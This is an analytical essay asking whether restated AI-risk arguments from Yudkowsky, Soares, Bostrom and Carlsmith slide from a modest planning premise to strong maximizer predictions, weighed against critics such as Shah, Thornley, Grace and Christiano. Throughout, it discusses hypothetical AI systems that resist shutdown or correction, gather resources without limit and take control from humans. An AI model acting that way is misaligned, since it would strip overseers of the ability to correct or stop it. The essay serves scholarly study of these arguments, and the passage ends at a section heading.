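# Do restated AI risk arguments defend weak premises and draw strong conclusions?

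## What did the original argument claim, and how was it restated?

Some researchers believe that unless their builders first solve several hard technical problems, very capable AI systems would take control of the future away from humans and quite possibly kill everyone. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, published early arguments for this view in 2007 and 2008. The best-known book on the subject is *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has defended the view for more than two decades.

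An influential version of the argument is based on decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. In this version, a very capable AI would behave as an expected utility maximizer, which would give it reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off. Critics attacked the premise about expected utility. Defenders now often restate the argument so that the AI need only be very good at planning. The conclusions have hardly changed, and some critics suspect defenders of motte-and-bailey, which here means arguing for the weaker premise while still relying on the stronger one to reach their conclusions.

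The philosopher Nicholas Shackel introduced the term "motte-and-bailey" in 2005. A motte-and-bailey castle had a stone tower on a mound (the motte) and, around it, pleasant land behind a ditch (the bailey). The tower was dark and damp, but defenders could retreat there under attack and return to the land once the attackers gave up. Shackel compared this to an arguer who wants to make a bold claim, retreats to a modest one that is easier to defend when challenged, and later returns to the bold one. Suppose a shopkeeper tells customers that a vitamin pill prevents colds. A doctor asks for evidence, and the shopkeeper replies that nobody denies the importance of good nutrition. Once the doctor leaves, the shopkeeper goes back to telling customers that the pill prevents colds.

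Good nutrition does matter, and the pill in the story might even work. The fault is treating a defence of the modest claim as a defence of the bold one. A critic can also accuse someone of this fault to avoid engaging with what they mean, as Randy Allen Harris, a professor of rhetoric, objected to Shackel.

In the AI case, the alleged motte is the *planning premise* that very capable AI will find and carry out plans that reliably bring about outcomes. The alleged bailey is a set of *maximizer predictions* that such an AI will acquire resources without limit, resist correction, and accept no lasting compromise with humans. The older argument explains why anyone would connect the two.

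### The argument from expected utility

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, explains the underlying idea with a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Weighting each payoff by its probability gives the bet an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = £3. Walking away is worth £0, so on money alone the bet is better.

But money is rarely all that matters. If the £4 is the bus fare home on a freezing night, losing it is much worse than the sum suggests. The person might score the win at +10, the loss at −30 and walking away at 0. The bet is now worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−30) = −10, and walking away is better. Decision theorists call such scores utilities. In general, the expected utility of an act *a* is

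EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world *s*, Cr(*s*) is the agent's credence in *s* (the probability the agent assigns to it), and U(*a*, *s*) is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in state *s*.

An *expected-utility maximizer* is an agent that always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value on one fixed scale. Bales points out that, for predicting an AI's behavior, it is enough that the AI acts as if it were maximizing, even if it never calculates these values.

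Omohundro and Yudkowsky supplied the opening steps of the older argument, and Bostrom gave the most general statement of the later ones.

1. An agent that does not act as an expected-utility maximizer will, in some situations, accept avoidable losses.
2. Very capable AI will not accept avoidable losses.
3. So very capable AI will act as an expected-utility maximizer.
4. Great intelligence can go with almost any utility function, and nobody yet knows how to give an AI one that reflects what humans care about.
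5. Under almost any utility function, more resources, continued operation and freedom from interference raise expected utility.
6. So very capable AI will by default gather resources and resist correction, and if it is far more capable than humans, it will succeed.

Someone who swaps five oranges for two apples, and then swaps the two apples for four oranges, has lost one orange and gained nothing. A trader willing to repeat the cycle will lose every orange. Decision theorists call such a sequence a money pump. A *coherence theorem* is a result said to show that every agent who departs from expected-utility maximization is vulnerable to this kind of loss.

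Bales reconstructs the argument that a capable AI would not be willing to throw things away. Engineers try to make their systems competent, the market keeps the competent ones and drops the rest, and AI increasingly helps to improve AI. If a willingness to throw things away is a form of incompetence, these processes should remove it. In his early version, Omohundro relied more on self-modification, arguing that an AI can edit its own code and would repair such a flaw once it noticed it.

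Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that intelligence can go with almost any final goal. His *instrumental convergence* thesis is that some means, such as resources, power and survival, serve almost any final goal. An AI built only to make paperclips can make more of them if it has more steel, and none if someone unplugs it. An AI built to prove theorems can likewise prove more with more computers, and none if it is unplugged. Bostrom also lists keeping one's present goals as a convergent means, since an agent whose goals change will stop working towards the old ones. This would lead an AI to resist correction.

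Instrumental convergence requires an agent with a final goal and enough understanding to see what would help achieve it. Expected utility is not part of the argument. The theorems were supposed to guarantee that a capable AI would have something like a final goal, and a single, stable one, whatever its makers intended.

### Why the coherence step came under attack

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that the guarantee rules out no behavior. For any agent, we can define a utility function that gives 1 to whatever action the agent takes after each possible history of events and 0 to every other action. The agent maximizes this function, and even a robot that only twitches maximizes one defined the same way. That robot gathers no resources, does not resist being unplugged, and loses nothing it values, since it never cared about oranges or apples. Every agent therefore acts as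 an expected-utility maximizer, so we can't conclude anything about power-seeking from that alone.

Shah thinks there are plausible reasons to expect AI with goals about the world, for instance that people will want to build it, and he did not conclude that AI is safe. He argued that these reasons are empirical claims about builders and training, and do not follow from mathematics.

Defenders have two replies. Some say that Yudkowsky never meant to derive goals from theorems, and that the theorems only describe how an agent with goals must act to pursue them well. If so, Shah's objection is correct but doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's argument. Others appeal to training. Much modern AI learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and an automatic process strengthens whatever led to high-scoring results. Training that scores later outcomes will remove behaviour that runs in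 circles, and is very unlikely to produce an AI that wants to twitch. This is a good reply, but it concedes Shah's point, because the argument now depends on the claim about training and the theorem only illustrates it.

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley went further and argued that the theorems do not exist in the form the argument needs. The most often cited result, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. This theorem does not involve losses. Showing that violating each axiom leads to loss requires a separate argument, and such arguments make assumptions of their own.

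Thornley focused on the axiom of completeness, under which an agent either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might have no preference. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg, but many people would still have no preference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with such gaps is not an expected-utility maximizer.

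A trader might try to exploit this gap by offering the album in exchange for the egg and a dollar, and then offering the egg alone in exchange for the album. An agent that accepts both trades loses a dollar, but its preferences don't require it to accept both. It can follow a policy of never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. After trading away the egg and the dollar, it would then decline the egg alone. It loses nothing by declining, since it never preferred the egg to the album. So an agent can avoid every loss of this type without maximizing expected utility, which means the opening step of the older argument is false as it stands.

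Shah disagreed with Thornley about how bad the mistake was. He said that short English descriptions of theorems routinely leave out some conditions, and that the complaint about completeness restated an objection people had already made. But they agreed that avoiding losses does not by itself make an agent an expected-utility maximizer.

Bales reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. Unlike Thornley, he suspects that the money pump argument for completeness works for modelling AI behaviour. He thinks the argument fails for another axiom, continuity. Suppose an agent will pay a penny to avoid some terrible outcome, whether its chance is one in ten or one in a billion billion. That agent violates continuity, so it cannot be a standard expected-utility maximizer. It may seem odd, but it never accepts a guaranteed loss, and nobody has found a money pump that exploits it.

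Bales also doubts that capable systems would make themselves immune to exploitation. Company boards face ruthless competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Two of three members may favour X over Y, two Y over Z, and two Z over X. Boards keep voting this way, presumably because nobody is ready to offer them the right sequence of trades. An exploiter would have to know the circular preferences and control the goods in question, and would usually find fraud or threats easier. Acting as a perfect maximizer across a detailed picture of the world would also take more computation than any real system could have, and effort spent on getting closer to that could instead go into, say, understanding the stock market.

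Bales still allows defenders to claim that pressure towards competence probably pushes AI some way towards expected-utility maximization, especially in situations it meets often. This claim is sensible, but much weaker than the one the older argument used. The maximizer predictions depend on what an AI would do if it had a real opportunity to take control from humans, and that situation is very different from everyday ones.

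### The argument without utility functions

The fullest source for the restated argument is a series of conversations that Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, held on Discord in September 2021. Ngo was the more optimistic of the two. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, moderated and wrote a summary of what he took Yudkowsky to be arguing.

Yudkowsky described the dangerous kind of thinking as a search for inputs that lead, through the workings of the world, to results with a high score. He said he was avoiding his usual terms because they had confused people. Elsewhere in the conversation, he complained that when he used the framework of expected utility to explain why a strong optimizer resists being shut down, listeners kept deciding to build something that optimized just as well without using explicit utilities.

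Yudkowsky's remedy was to talk about what an AI accomplishes rather than its internal design. After the transcript appeared, a reader proposed a distinction between "outcome pumps", which reliably produce a result from many starting points, and "consequentialists", which model the future and choose actions for their expected effects. The reader asked whether every outcome pump had to be a consequentialist, given that fires and black holes seem to be exceptions. Yudkowsky told the reader to forget about consequentialists in that sense and to think entirely about "powerful outcome pumps". He said one should understand the work before the engine that does it. On this view, the danger lies in effective plans, whatever process finds them.

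Assembled from Yudkowsky's remarks and Soares's summary, the *restated argument* runs as follows.

1. Some feats that would decide the world's future need a long series of clever actions that steer events into a narrow range of outcomes.
2. A plan that achieves this in many different circumstances must contain ways of noticing obstacles and getting back on target.
3. Developers will go on improving AI until it can find and carry out plans of this quality.
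4. The quality of a plan settles nothing about its target, and developers do not know how to set the target reliably.
5. Human attempts to shut the AI down or redirect it are obstacles like any other, and resources and control help with almost any target.
6. So by default such an AI resists correction, takes what it needs, and leaves humanity with no future.

Soares compared a good plan to a laser, because its actions support one another much as a laser's light waves keep in step. He thought GPT-3, then the best-known language model, could not have produced such a plan. Asked how to save the world, it would have suggested impossible actions and others that worked against each other. Soares argued that a coherent plan can get around obstacles, which he likened to fog and mirrors in the laser's path. These obstacles include humans who switch off the AI or try to change its goals. People who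 want a safe AI are therefore asking for a plan that overcomes every kind of interference except theirs. Soares called this a very unnatural thing to ask for, though he and Yudkowsky both accepted that someone with a deep enough understanding could build such an AI.

Yudkowsky argued by analogy that training would produce such planners. A system trained to drive red cars superbly will also be able to drive blue ones, because the two skills are nearly the same. Likewise, he thought, the patterns of thought that solve very hard problems in one field are close to those that would work for outwitting people. Natural selection favored human ancestors who were good at chipping flint and scheming against each other, and their descendants used the resulting brains to build nuclear reactors.

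He also needed a reason why humanity could not simply stay with weaker systems, and for this he relied on a prediction about politics. In his best case, only a few groups would have dangerous AI for the first three months to two years. Within that time, one of them would have to use it to do something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a version that destroys the world. His usual example, which he did not recommend, was to have tiny self-replicating machines melt the world's graphics processors, the chips AI runs on. Ngo disagreed mainly with this part of the argument. He accepted that AI with unlimited planning ability would be extremely dangerous, but expected that earlier systems, superhuman at science but with little drive of their own, could help solve the problem first.

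Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, restated the argument more cautiously in the same year. His version concerns AI with three properties. *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. *Agentic planning* means using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. *Strategic awareness* means that those models represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over humans. Carlsmith argued step by step that people will have strong incentives to build such systems, that it will be hard to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways, and that some of their power-seeking could permanently disempower humanity. He assigned a separate probability to each step.

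These definitions mention objectives but not utility functions. Carlsmith assumes an AI that pursues objectives and asks what happens if they are the wrong ones. Because he doesn't try to derive the objectives from skill at planning, his premises are stronger than a premise that says only that the AI can plan well, and they are easier to check.

### What changed and what did not

The restated argument drops the claim that avoiding losses makes an agent an expected-utility maximizer, and with it the claim that capable AI will be one. The objections of Shah, Thornley and Bales therefore don't directly affect it. The restated claim is about planners, and an AI with a few preferential gaps can still plan extremely well. A twitching robot is not a counterexample because it cannot plan.

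The restatement keeps most of the other claims in a different form. Orthogonality becomes the claim that a plan's quality doesn't determine its target. Instrumental convergence becomes the claim that control and resources help with almost any target. Resistance to correction now follows from a good plan's ability to get past obstacles, rather than from an agent's interest in protecting its utility function. The conclusion is as grim as before. Yudkowsky told Ngo that humanity, on its present course, was "well over an order of magnitude away from surviving", unless a miracle occurred. He insisted that this was a conditional forecast, and that better methods could in principle make the problem tractable.

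Yudkowsky himself seems not to have given up the stronger premise. In the same conversation with Ngo in which he spoke of search and outcomes, he described utility, while discussing coherence, as the one known structure at which a dozen mathematical spotlights point. He said that training a system not to make foolish trades makes it an imperfect shadow of that structure, and that its power comes from the resemblance. In his summary, Soares likewise cites a wide variety of theorems as showing that a plan that does not trip over itself is coherent. When Ngo and Yudkowsky resumed the debate, Yudkowsky called the vocabulary of consequentialism a step down from expected utility and said that something is lost when one gives up the more technical concept.

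So Yudkowsky talked about planning at least partly to teach the older idea to people who had struggled with its mathematics. The dates fit this reading. Shah's criticism came three years before the conversations, but Thornley's came two years after them and cannot have prompted the change. Yudkowsky had used the outcome pump even earlier, in a story he wrote in 2002 and 2003. He also warned Ngo against inferring his central beliefs from whatever he happened to be explaining. He said he talked at length about the points where a particular listener got stuck, which years earlier had been orthogonality and instrumental convergence.

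A weakness of this defence is that if planning is a simplified route to expected utility, objections to expected utility still matter to anyone who follows it all the way.

Ngo pressed this point in the follow-up conversation. He argued that if expected utility theory was as deep as Yudkowsky thought, it should have produced some surprising predictions that came true, and he asked for examples. Yudkowsky answered that people want some things more than others, think some events are more likely than others, and favour actions that will probably lead to what they want. As evidence he offered the Apollo programme, in which creatures that evolved to run around the savanna went to the moon. He said his fears about AI rested on nothing more exotic than this. The answer didn't satisfy Ngo, because any theory can fit facts that everyone already knows, and he wanted to find out whether Yudkowsky had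 correctly derived his alarming predictions from the theory.

At one point Yudkowsky predicted that a large network trained until it solves many new kinds of problem will, by default, assign weights to features of outcomes and to the possible paths by which events might unfold, then roughly multiply the two to divide its resources among competing plans. This amounts to expected-utility maximization. The claim is substantive and may be true, but it goes well beyond the observation that people want things, and beyond the planning premise. A system can be superb at finding a plan for whatever target it is given, and later work just as hard for a different one. One could still describe it as an expected-utility maximizer whose utility function rewards serving the latest target. But an AI with a lasting goal of making paperclips, the sort that the maximizer predictions describe, would change targets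 only if that led to more paperclips.

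## What exactly are the critics charging?

Many critics think the restated argument treats being able to work towards any target as the same as having one lasting goal, though the two are different. They make this complaint in four ways, all of which people call "motte-and-bailey". Only one fits Shackel's description, and each needs its own kind of evidence. Examples from the vitamin trade can illustrate all four.

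An *equivocation* uses one term in two senses in the same argument. For example, someone might argue that good nutrition prevents illness, that a vitamin pill is good nutrition, and that the pill therefore prevents illness. "Good nutrition" means a decent diet in the first premise and anything with vitamins in it in the second. To prove an equivocation, a critic has to write out both meanings and show that neither one, used throughout, makes all the premises true.

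An argument has a *missing inference* when its words keep the same meaning throughout but it skips a step needed to reach the conclusion. An example is the argument that extra vitamin C prevents colds because sailors who lacked vitamin C fell ill. To show that an inference is missing, a critic has to describe how the premises could be true and the conclusion false, and check that the writer hasn't supplied the step elsewhere.

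To prove a *motte-and-bailey*, a critic must show that one person made a bold claim, retreated to a modest one, and then made the bold claim again without a new argument for it.

In a *divided community*, one shopkeeper says that nutrition matters, and another says that the pill prevents colds. A doctor who visits both may feel that shopkeepers keep changing their story, although neither of them has. To criticize anyone for this, the doctor would have to show that the second shopkeeper answers doubts about the pill by retreating to the first one's more modest claim.

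### Two kinds of goal-directedness

Katja Grace, of the research project AI Impacts, wrote one of the most detailed critiques, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Grace first set out the case for existential risk in three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed; if so, the outcomes they want will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe; and such systems will be able to take control of the future.

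In her first objection, Grace doubted that the first two steps refer to the same kind of goal-directedness. For the first step, people give three reasons to expect goal-directed AI: it would be economically valuable, training may produce it by accident, and coherence arguments suggest that a system with some goals will become more consistent in pursuing them. The second step needs a kind of goal-directedness that makes most goals dangerous.

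Utility maximization would make most goals dangerous, because a maximizer has a reason to control anything that affects its chances of success. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be cubes. They could agree on red cubes, but if either project might fail for lack of energy, they are probably in conflict.

However, a system can tend to bring about an outcome in many circumstances without taking every opportunity to do so. Grace calls a machine that pushes towards goals without maximizing utility a *pseudo-agent*. No physical system can maximize perfectly, so every real goal-directed thing, including a person, is a pseudo-agent, though some come closer to maximizing than others. Her spectrum starts with a thermostat, followed by a thermostat that intelligently controls the windows. Much further along is a system that keeps the room at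 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the owner's culture and building a mining empire. Grace thinks humans may not be very far along this spectrum, but are already enough like maximizers to be alarming.

She argues that AI could be useful while resembling a maximizer even less than people do. A robot might tidy a house by following a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It would reliably tidy the house, but it would not look for strange new ways to do so, and nothing in it would push it to become more consistent.

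Buyers might prefer a less goal-directed system, even though a maximizer would be best at what they want, taking an objective and working out the strategy. If a maximizer with a slightly wrong objective does great damage, it will also do smaller damage that buyers notice, which gives them a reason to avoid it. Grace points out that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. She still expects AI systems to have more agency than would be good for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer.

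Grace concedes that coherence arguments favour maximization in particular, but doubts that a system repairing its own preferences would always end up maximizing. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges as sometimes better and sometimes worse than pears, so it decides to value the two equally, but its preferences are still circular. Grace guesses that such failed repairs are rarer than successful ones, but she doesn't know.

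Grace objects partly that "goal-directed" may change its meaning between steps of the argument, which would be equivocation, and partly that an inference is missing. Her objection can't show that any particular person is using a motte-and-bailey, because she assembled the argument herself from wide reading and many conversations, and she allowed that someone might already have filled the gaps.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, tried to fill these gaps by settling on one meaning of "goal-directed". They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably ensures that some objective is achieved, a definition that doesn't rely on utility maximization. They expect people to build such systems because people want objectives achieved. The danger then depends on how hard the objectives are. An AI that drives a car can be both reliable and harmless.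 But if all of humanity currently can't achieve something, a system that reliably achieves it must, almost by definition, find new ways to do so. Jenner and Treutlein argue that most of these ways involve steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people.

They also argue that competition makes objectives harder to achieve. A party might win an election with an AI that places advertisements extremely well. Once the other party has one too, winning requires something better. As for Grace's cautious buyers, Jenner and Treutlein agree that people won't knowingly build AI that leads to disaster. But people might not notice a slow decline, or their safety methods might work up to some level of AI ability and then suddenly fail.

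One reader made the more practical objection that the rules of Grace's tidying robot stop working if someone is standing in the kitchen when it raises its arms. Designers are therefore under pressure to build systems that handle surprises better than a list of reflexes can.

These are good replies to the suggestion that rule-following machines will be enough. They also remove the ambiguity, because Jenner and Treutlein keep to their definition. Their argument now depends mostly on their claim about dangerous steps, which is hard to assess because "acquiring resources" covers so much. A plan to cure a disease might involve buying laboratory equipment, which is very different from acquiring resources without limit. Jenner and Treutlein accept that safe routes to hard objectives should exist, and argue that nobody yet knows how to make an AI take them. They believe any plan for making the world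 permanently safe from AI would be hard enough to be catastrophic by default, but admit that this rests on fuzzy intuitions.

### What it means for an AI to want something

Soares, whose summary supplied much of the restated argument, returned to the subject in 2023 in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. He proposed that an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to talk that way if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

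On this definition, an AI that succeeds at long and difficult projects almost has to want things. Such projects go wrong in unexpected ways, and a system that goes off course at every setback won't finish them. Soares also claimed, while saying he had even less argument for it, that the AI's target need not be the one its programmers intended. For example, evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans invented birth control. He concluded, as in his earlier summary, that such an AI would treat an attempt to shut it down as just another obstacle.

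Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, objected in the comments on Soares's post that a system might be very good at working out which action would produce the most X, and equally good at doing the same for Y when asked. Agents built from language models already adjust to obstacles in pursuit of whatever the prompt requests, and a new prompt gives them a new target. Arguments for catastrophe depend on an AI having wants that people can neither control nor test. Christiano thought the post was persuasive mostly because it equivocated between definitions of "want", which he called a "semantic motte and bailey". He did expect more powerful systems to be more likely to want things, especially reward or something that reliably accompanies it, but he disputed the claim that skill at long tasks already amounts to wanting in the dangerous sense.

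Christiano's comment is the clearest case of a critic applying the label to the planning restatement itself, and there are few others. Most critics of the restatement allege an ambiguity or a missing step without using the label. Christiano's complaint is about the meaning of one word, and he didn't document Soares retreating from a bold claim and later returning to it.

Replacing "want" with Soares's definition throughout is the way to test for equivocation. An agent that follows prompts then counts as wanting things, because it keeps bringing about its target despite obstacles. Whether it resists shutdown depends on whether it treats an order to stop as an obstacle to its old target or as a new target. *Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished dialogue between two researchers, also distinguishes a system with a fixed goal in every context from one that can pursue goals well but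 whose goals may depend on the context. Soares's birth control example gives a reason to expect wrong targets, but less reason to expect targets that instructions can't change, since nothing in human evolution resembled training to follow a user's instructions. The pseudonymous writer Violet Hour develops this kind of doubt at length in *Two Tales of AI Takeover*.

A commenter who defended Soares agreed that an AI that wants whatever its prompt tells it to want would be very safe, but said it would still want things. The commenter argued that the post's title was about wanting, not hidden, uncontrollable wanting, and that people should settle whether AIs want things before arguing about control. This is a reasonable way to divide a long argument, but it concedes much of Christiano's point, because wanting in this sense isn't a threat without a further argument about control.

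Another defender thought critics had replaced the question of whether an AI can do something without wanting anything with the question of whether it can do it without wanting that particular thing. A person can explain how to destroy the world without wanting to destroy it, but they still have some reason for answering. On this view, an AI that can answer sufficiently hard and varied questions would probably have goals too, and answering questions is unlikely to be the main one. If true, this claim about what training produces would supply what Christiano found missing, but the commenter offered little evidence for it.

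Another reader illustrated the difficulty with chess. A chess program plans very well but does nothing if its opponent turns over the board. If the program wants to win, then knowing that an AI wants something tells us little about how it will behave in the world, and if it doesn't, then an AI can plan far ahead without wanting anything. Soares had already granted that chess programs show some want-like behaviour and described the difference as one of degree.

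Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, later reviewed the post and found nothing in it that proves humanity is doomed. He didn't think Soares had claimed to prove that, but he thought the post gave the impression of a new argument for doom, and that this had confused commenters. If he is right, readers may have come away with a stronger claim than Soares made.

### A football stadium and a step left out

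MIRI has published a summary of AI risk called "The Problem". *MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution* (2025) accuses it of an error in reasoning about probability. An earlier version of the post called the error equivocation, which shows how easily the two complaints are confused.

The post begins with someone guessing how many children a new acquaintance has. They reason that the number is a non-negative integer that fits into 32 bits of computer memory, and that almost all such integers are greater than a million, so the acquaintance probably has more than a million children. Both statements about integers are true, but the person guessing has forgotten that the number counts children.

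In general, suppose someone wants the probability of *A* given *X*. They notice that *X* implies some vaguer condition *Y*, and work out the probability of *A* given *Y* instead. Let *X* be that an AI builds football stadiums on its own, *Y* that it shows many goal-directed behaviours, and *A* that it tries to eliminate agents who threaten it. Imagining a stadium builder at work makes *Y* plausible, since it must deal with unreliable suppliers and negotiate with planners. The same exercise doesn't reveal any need to eliminate anyone. To reach *A*, the argument forgets the stadium and applies the instrumental convergence thesis to goal-directed agents in general. (The philosopher David Thorstad examines the mathematical case for that thesis in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*.)

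The post allows two ways to repair the argument. The AI might have to work while under attack, and so need to deal with threats. Or a capable AI with some marks of goal-directedness might acquire the others too, because training generalizes. The author doubts this second hypothesis, but mainly argues that anyone who relies on it should state it.

Some readers replied that building a stadium is too easy an example. Humans already build stadiums, so they can divide the work into familiar parts and check the results. These readers argued that to eliminate all diseases, people might have to let AI systems create other systems that nobody understands. The author answered that curing diseases is harder but still consists largely of excellent science, negotiation and project management.

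Another reader used probability theory to defend MIRI. Since *X* implies *Y*,

P(*X* | *Y*) ≤ P(not *A* | *Y*) / P(not *A* | *X*).

Suppose 99% of goal-directed agents would eliminate threats, but only half of stadium builders would. Then stadium builders make up at most 0.01 / 0.5, or 2%, of goal-directed agents. So replacing *X* with *Y* is badly misleading only if the systems in question are a tiny and unusual part of the larger class. The reader thought that AI that achieves long-term objectives is instead the standard example of the agents that instrumental convergence describes.

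The inequality is correct, but it doesn't settle the dispute. As the author replied, nobody has specified how to count possible goal-directed agents, and AI that completes any particular list of tasks will be a tiny share of them on almost any count. Even if dangerous agents typically achieve long-term goals, it doesn't follow that agents that achieve such goals are typically dangerous. MIRI's argument needs a reason to think that the AI people will actually build resembles the general class in this respect. The critics are therefore charging that the argument is missing an inference, and the charge is fairly strong.

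### From possible to likely

The most explicit motte-and-bailey charge concerns Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes three claims. The motte is the thesis read as a claim about what is possible. The "inner bailey" is that there is a substantial chance that AI will be unfriendly. The "outer bailey" is that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated, so AI is extremely unlikely to share human aims. According to the essay, arguments for the motte provide almost no evidence about how likely unfriendly AI is.

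The word "orthogonal" encourages the confusion, because many people take it to mean "uncorrelated". In a small poll, 14 of 16 respondents said the thesis implies that intelligence and goals are unrelated or only extremely weakly related, though some may have meant only that neither logically implies the other. When the essay's author reworded the poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility, but by then someone had commented that the statistical reading was clearly false. These results don't establish how common the mistake is, and the author's own estimate ranged from 20% to 80% of the effective altruists who knew the thesis.

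The essay also gives published examples. A paper on resilient foods cites Bostrom for the claim that an AI's goals are essentially arbitrary. The philosopher William MacAskill, describing the scenario most closely associated with Bostrom's book, wrote that the AI's aims would almost certainly differ from humanity's. The author also recalls several conversations in which people answered doubts about the level of risk by paraphrasing Bostrom's image of intelligence and motivation as orthogonal axes. Those people were defending a claim about likelihood with a claim about possibility, which comes close to a motte-and-bailey. But the published evidence is mostly consistent with a divided community, in which some people cite a modest thesis to support a bold conclusion. The author did not think that Bostrom or Stuart Armstrong, who wrote another well-known paper on the thesis, meant to mislead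 anyone.

The AI safety communicator Robert Miles has argued for the bold claim. He says the space of possible goals is enormous and only a tiny part of it is acceptable, so people should expect an AI's goals to fall outside that part unless they have a specific reason to think otherwise. The essay offers such a reason, namely that most developers want AI with human-compatible motives and will aim for it. The restated argument has the same ambiguity when it says that the quality of a plan doesn't settle its goal. Read as a statement of possibility, this is hard to deny but doesn't make a bad goal likely. To show that a bad goal is likely, the argument needs the further claim that developers can't reliably set the goal.

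The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, also charged that the standard argument equivocates on "intelligence." They reconstructed the argument as having two premises: the orthogonality thesis, and the claim that superintelligent AI would be out of human control. They argued that escaping human control requires general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on goals, while orthogonality holds only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to an end. If so, no single meaning of "intelligence" makes both premises true.

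This is the right form for an equivocation charge, but readers had a good answer. An AI could reflect on ethics as well as any philosopher and conclude that making paperclips is wrong, yet might still not be motivated to stop. Orthogonality concerns what motivates an agent, and doesn't limit what it can consider. If both premises refer to general intelligence, the argument survives unless understanding ethics also changes what an agent wants. Müller and Cannon concluded only that the argument as they reconstructed it was invalid, not that AI is safe.

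The writer John David Pressman makes this charge about the word "doom", which he says people use for seven different outcomes. In one, humans live on but feel pointless because machines do everything better. In another, the human population shrinks as machines become cheaper workers and soldiers. In a third, a new intelligent species kills humanity but goes on to fill the universe with lives worth having. He considers this an atrocity, but much less bad than a universe of paperclips. He calls the conflation a seven-way motte-and-bailey that creates an illusion of agreement for political purposes, and tentatively suggests that it is subconscious.

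Pressman has a point that "doom" is vague, since two people who both fear it may expect very different events and favour very different policies. He also says that someone who stops believing in one outcome tends to move their anxiety to another, which would be a retreat within one person's mind. But his account of how such conversations go is a satirical sketch, not a record of anyone's statements, so it is better evidence of a vague word and a divided community than of a tactic.

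### Do the arguments need a maximizer?

On LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, one critic complained that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* mostly describes AI that has fixed goals from the moment someone turns it on and pursues them ruthlessly. Language models turned out differently. People describe the program they want in ordinary language, and the model usually interprets the request correctly.

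A defender replied that the argument had only ever concerned systems that can autonomously optimize the world as humans do, but better. It doesn't cover all AI, which includes harmless programs such as a hand-written opponent in a shooting game. Companies are trying to build the systems it does cover, so the harmlessness of a current model shows only that they haven't yet succeeded. The defender's core argument was that coherence theorems and utility maximization give reason to think any such system would have potentially catastrophic failure modes.

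This answers critics who point to a chatbot and say the question is settled. But other critics dispute that every system that can optimize the world is dangerous in this way, and narrowing the subject doesn't establish that claim. According to one reader, a proof would have to show that almost all agents that do well enough at hard enough tasks are highly coherent by some measure, and that such agents also resist correction or become dangerous when their values are slightly wrong. None of the classic theorems quite shows this.

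Another reader asked whether humans and companies behave like paperclip maximizers. The defender answered that people who care only about accumulating resources tend to accumulate them. The reader saw no sign that such people end up with much more than people who care somewhat about wealth and also make time for golf. Jeremy Gillen, a researcher who defends coherence arguments, granted that an agent can have strong preferences about how things happen as well as about results. He thought this weakened the inference from coherence to resisting correction, but that such preferences would help only if designers had a lot of control over the AI's preferences and those preferences stayed stable.

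In the same discussion, someone else who feared catastrophe called coherence theorems an unnecessary distraction, arguing that an AI with odd and conflicting goals would still take everything people have if it cared little about their property or wellbeing. So one defender put the theorems at the core of the argument and another wanted to leave them out. A critic who answered both would think the premise had changed, although neither defender had changed position. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, likewise complain that there is no standard argument to respond to.

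Defenders can add that people ordinarily improve arguments by replacing a premise with a weaker one. Jenner and Treutlein still consider utility maximization important, but left it out because they thought they could make their case without it. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, facing a similar accusation about effective altruism, replied that the easily defended view is sometimes the one a person really wants to defend.

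This is a good answer to an accusation of dishonesty. Yudkowsky praised expected utility openly in the same conversations in which he argued from planning, which he probably wouldn't have done if he were trying to hide the bolder premise. But the answer doesn't supply a missing inference. A prediction that follows from a strong premise may not follow from a weaker one, so defenders who no longer assume that an AI is a maximizer need a new argument that it will behave like one, starting with the claim that an AI which plans well will have a lasting goal of its own.

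## Does skill at planning imply a fixed goal?

A planner needs a goal while it is planning, but it may not need to keep that goal for later tasks. The *fixed-goal claim* is that training gives an AI preferences that persist across tasks and concern outcomes beyond the current task. In *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, Violet Hour argues that this claim doesn't follow from skill at planning and that nobody has yet made a good separate case for it.

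### Rats, ants and cacti

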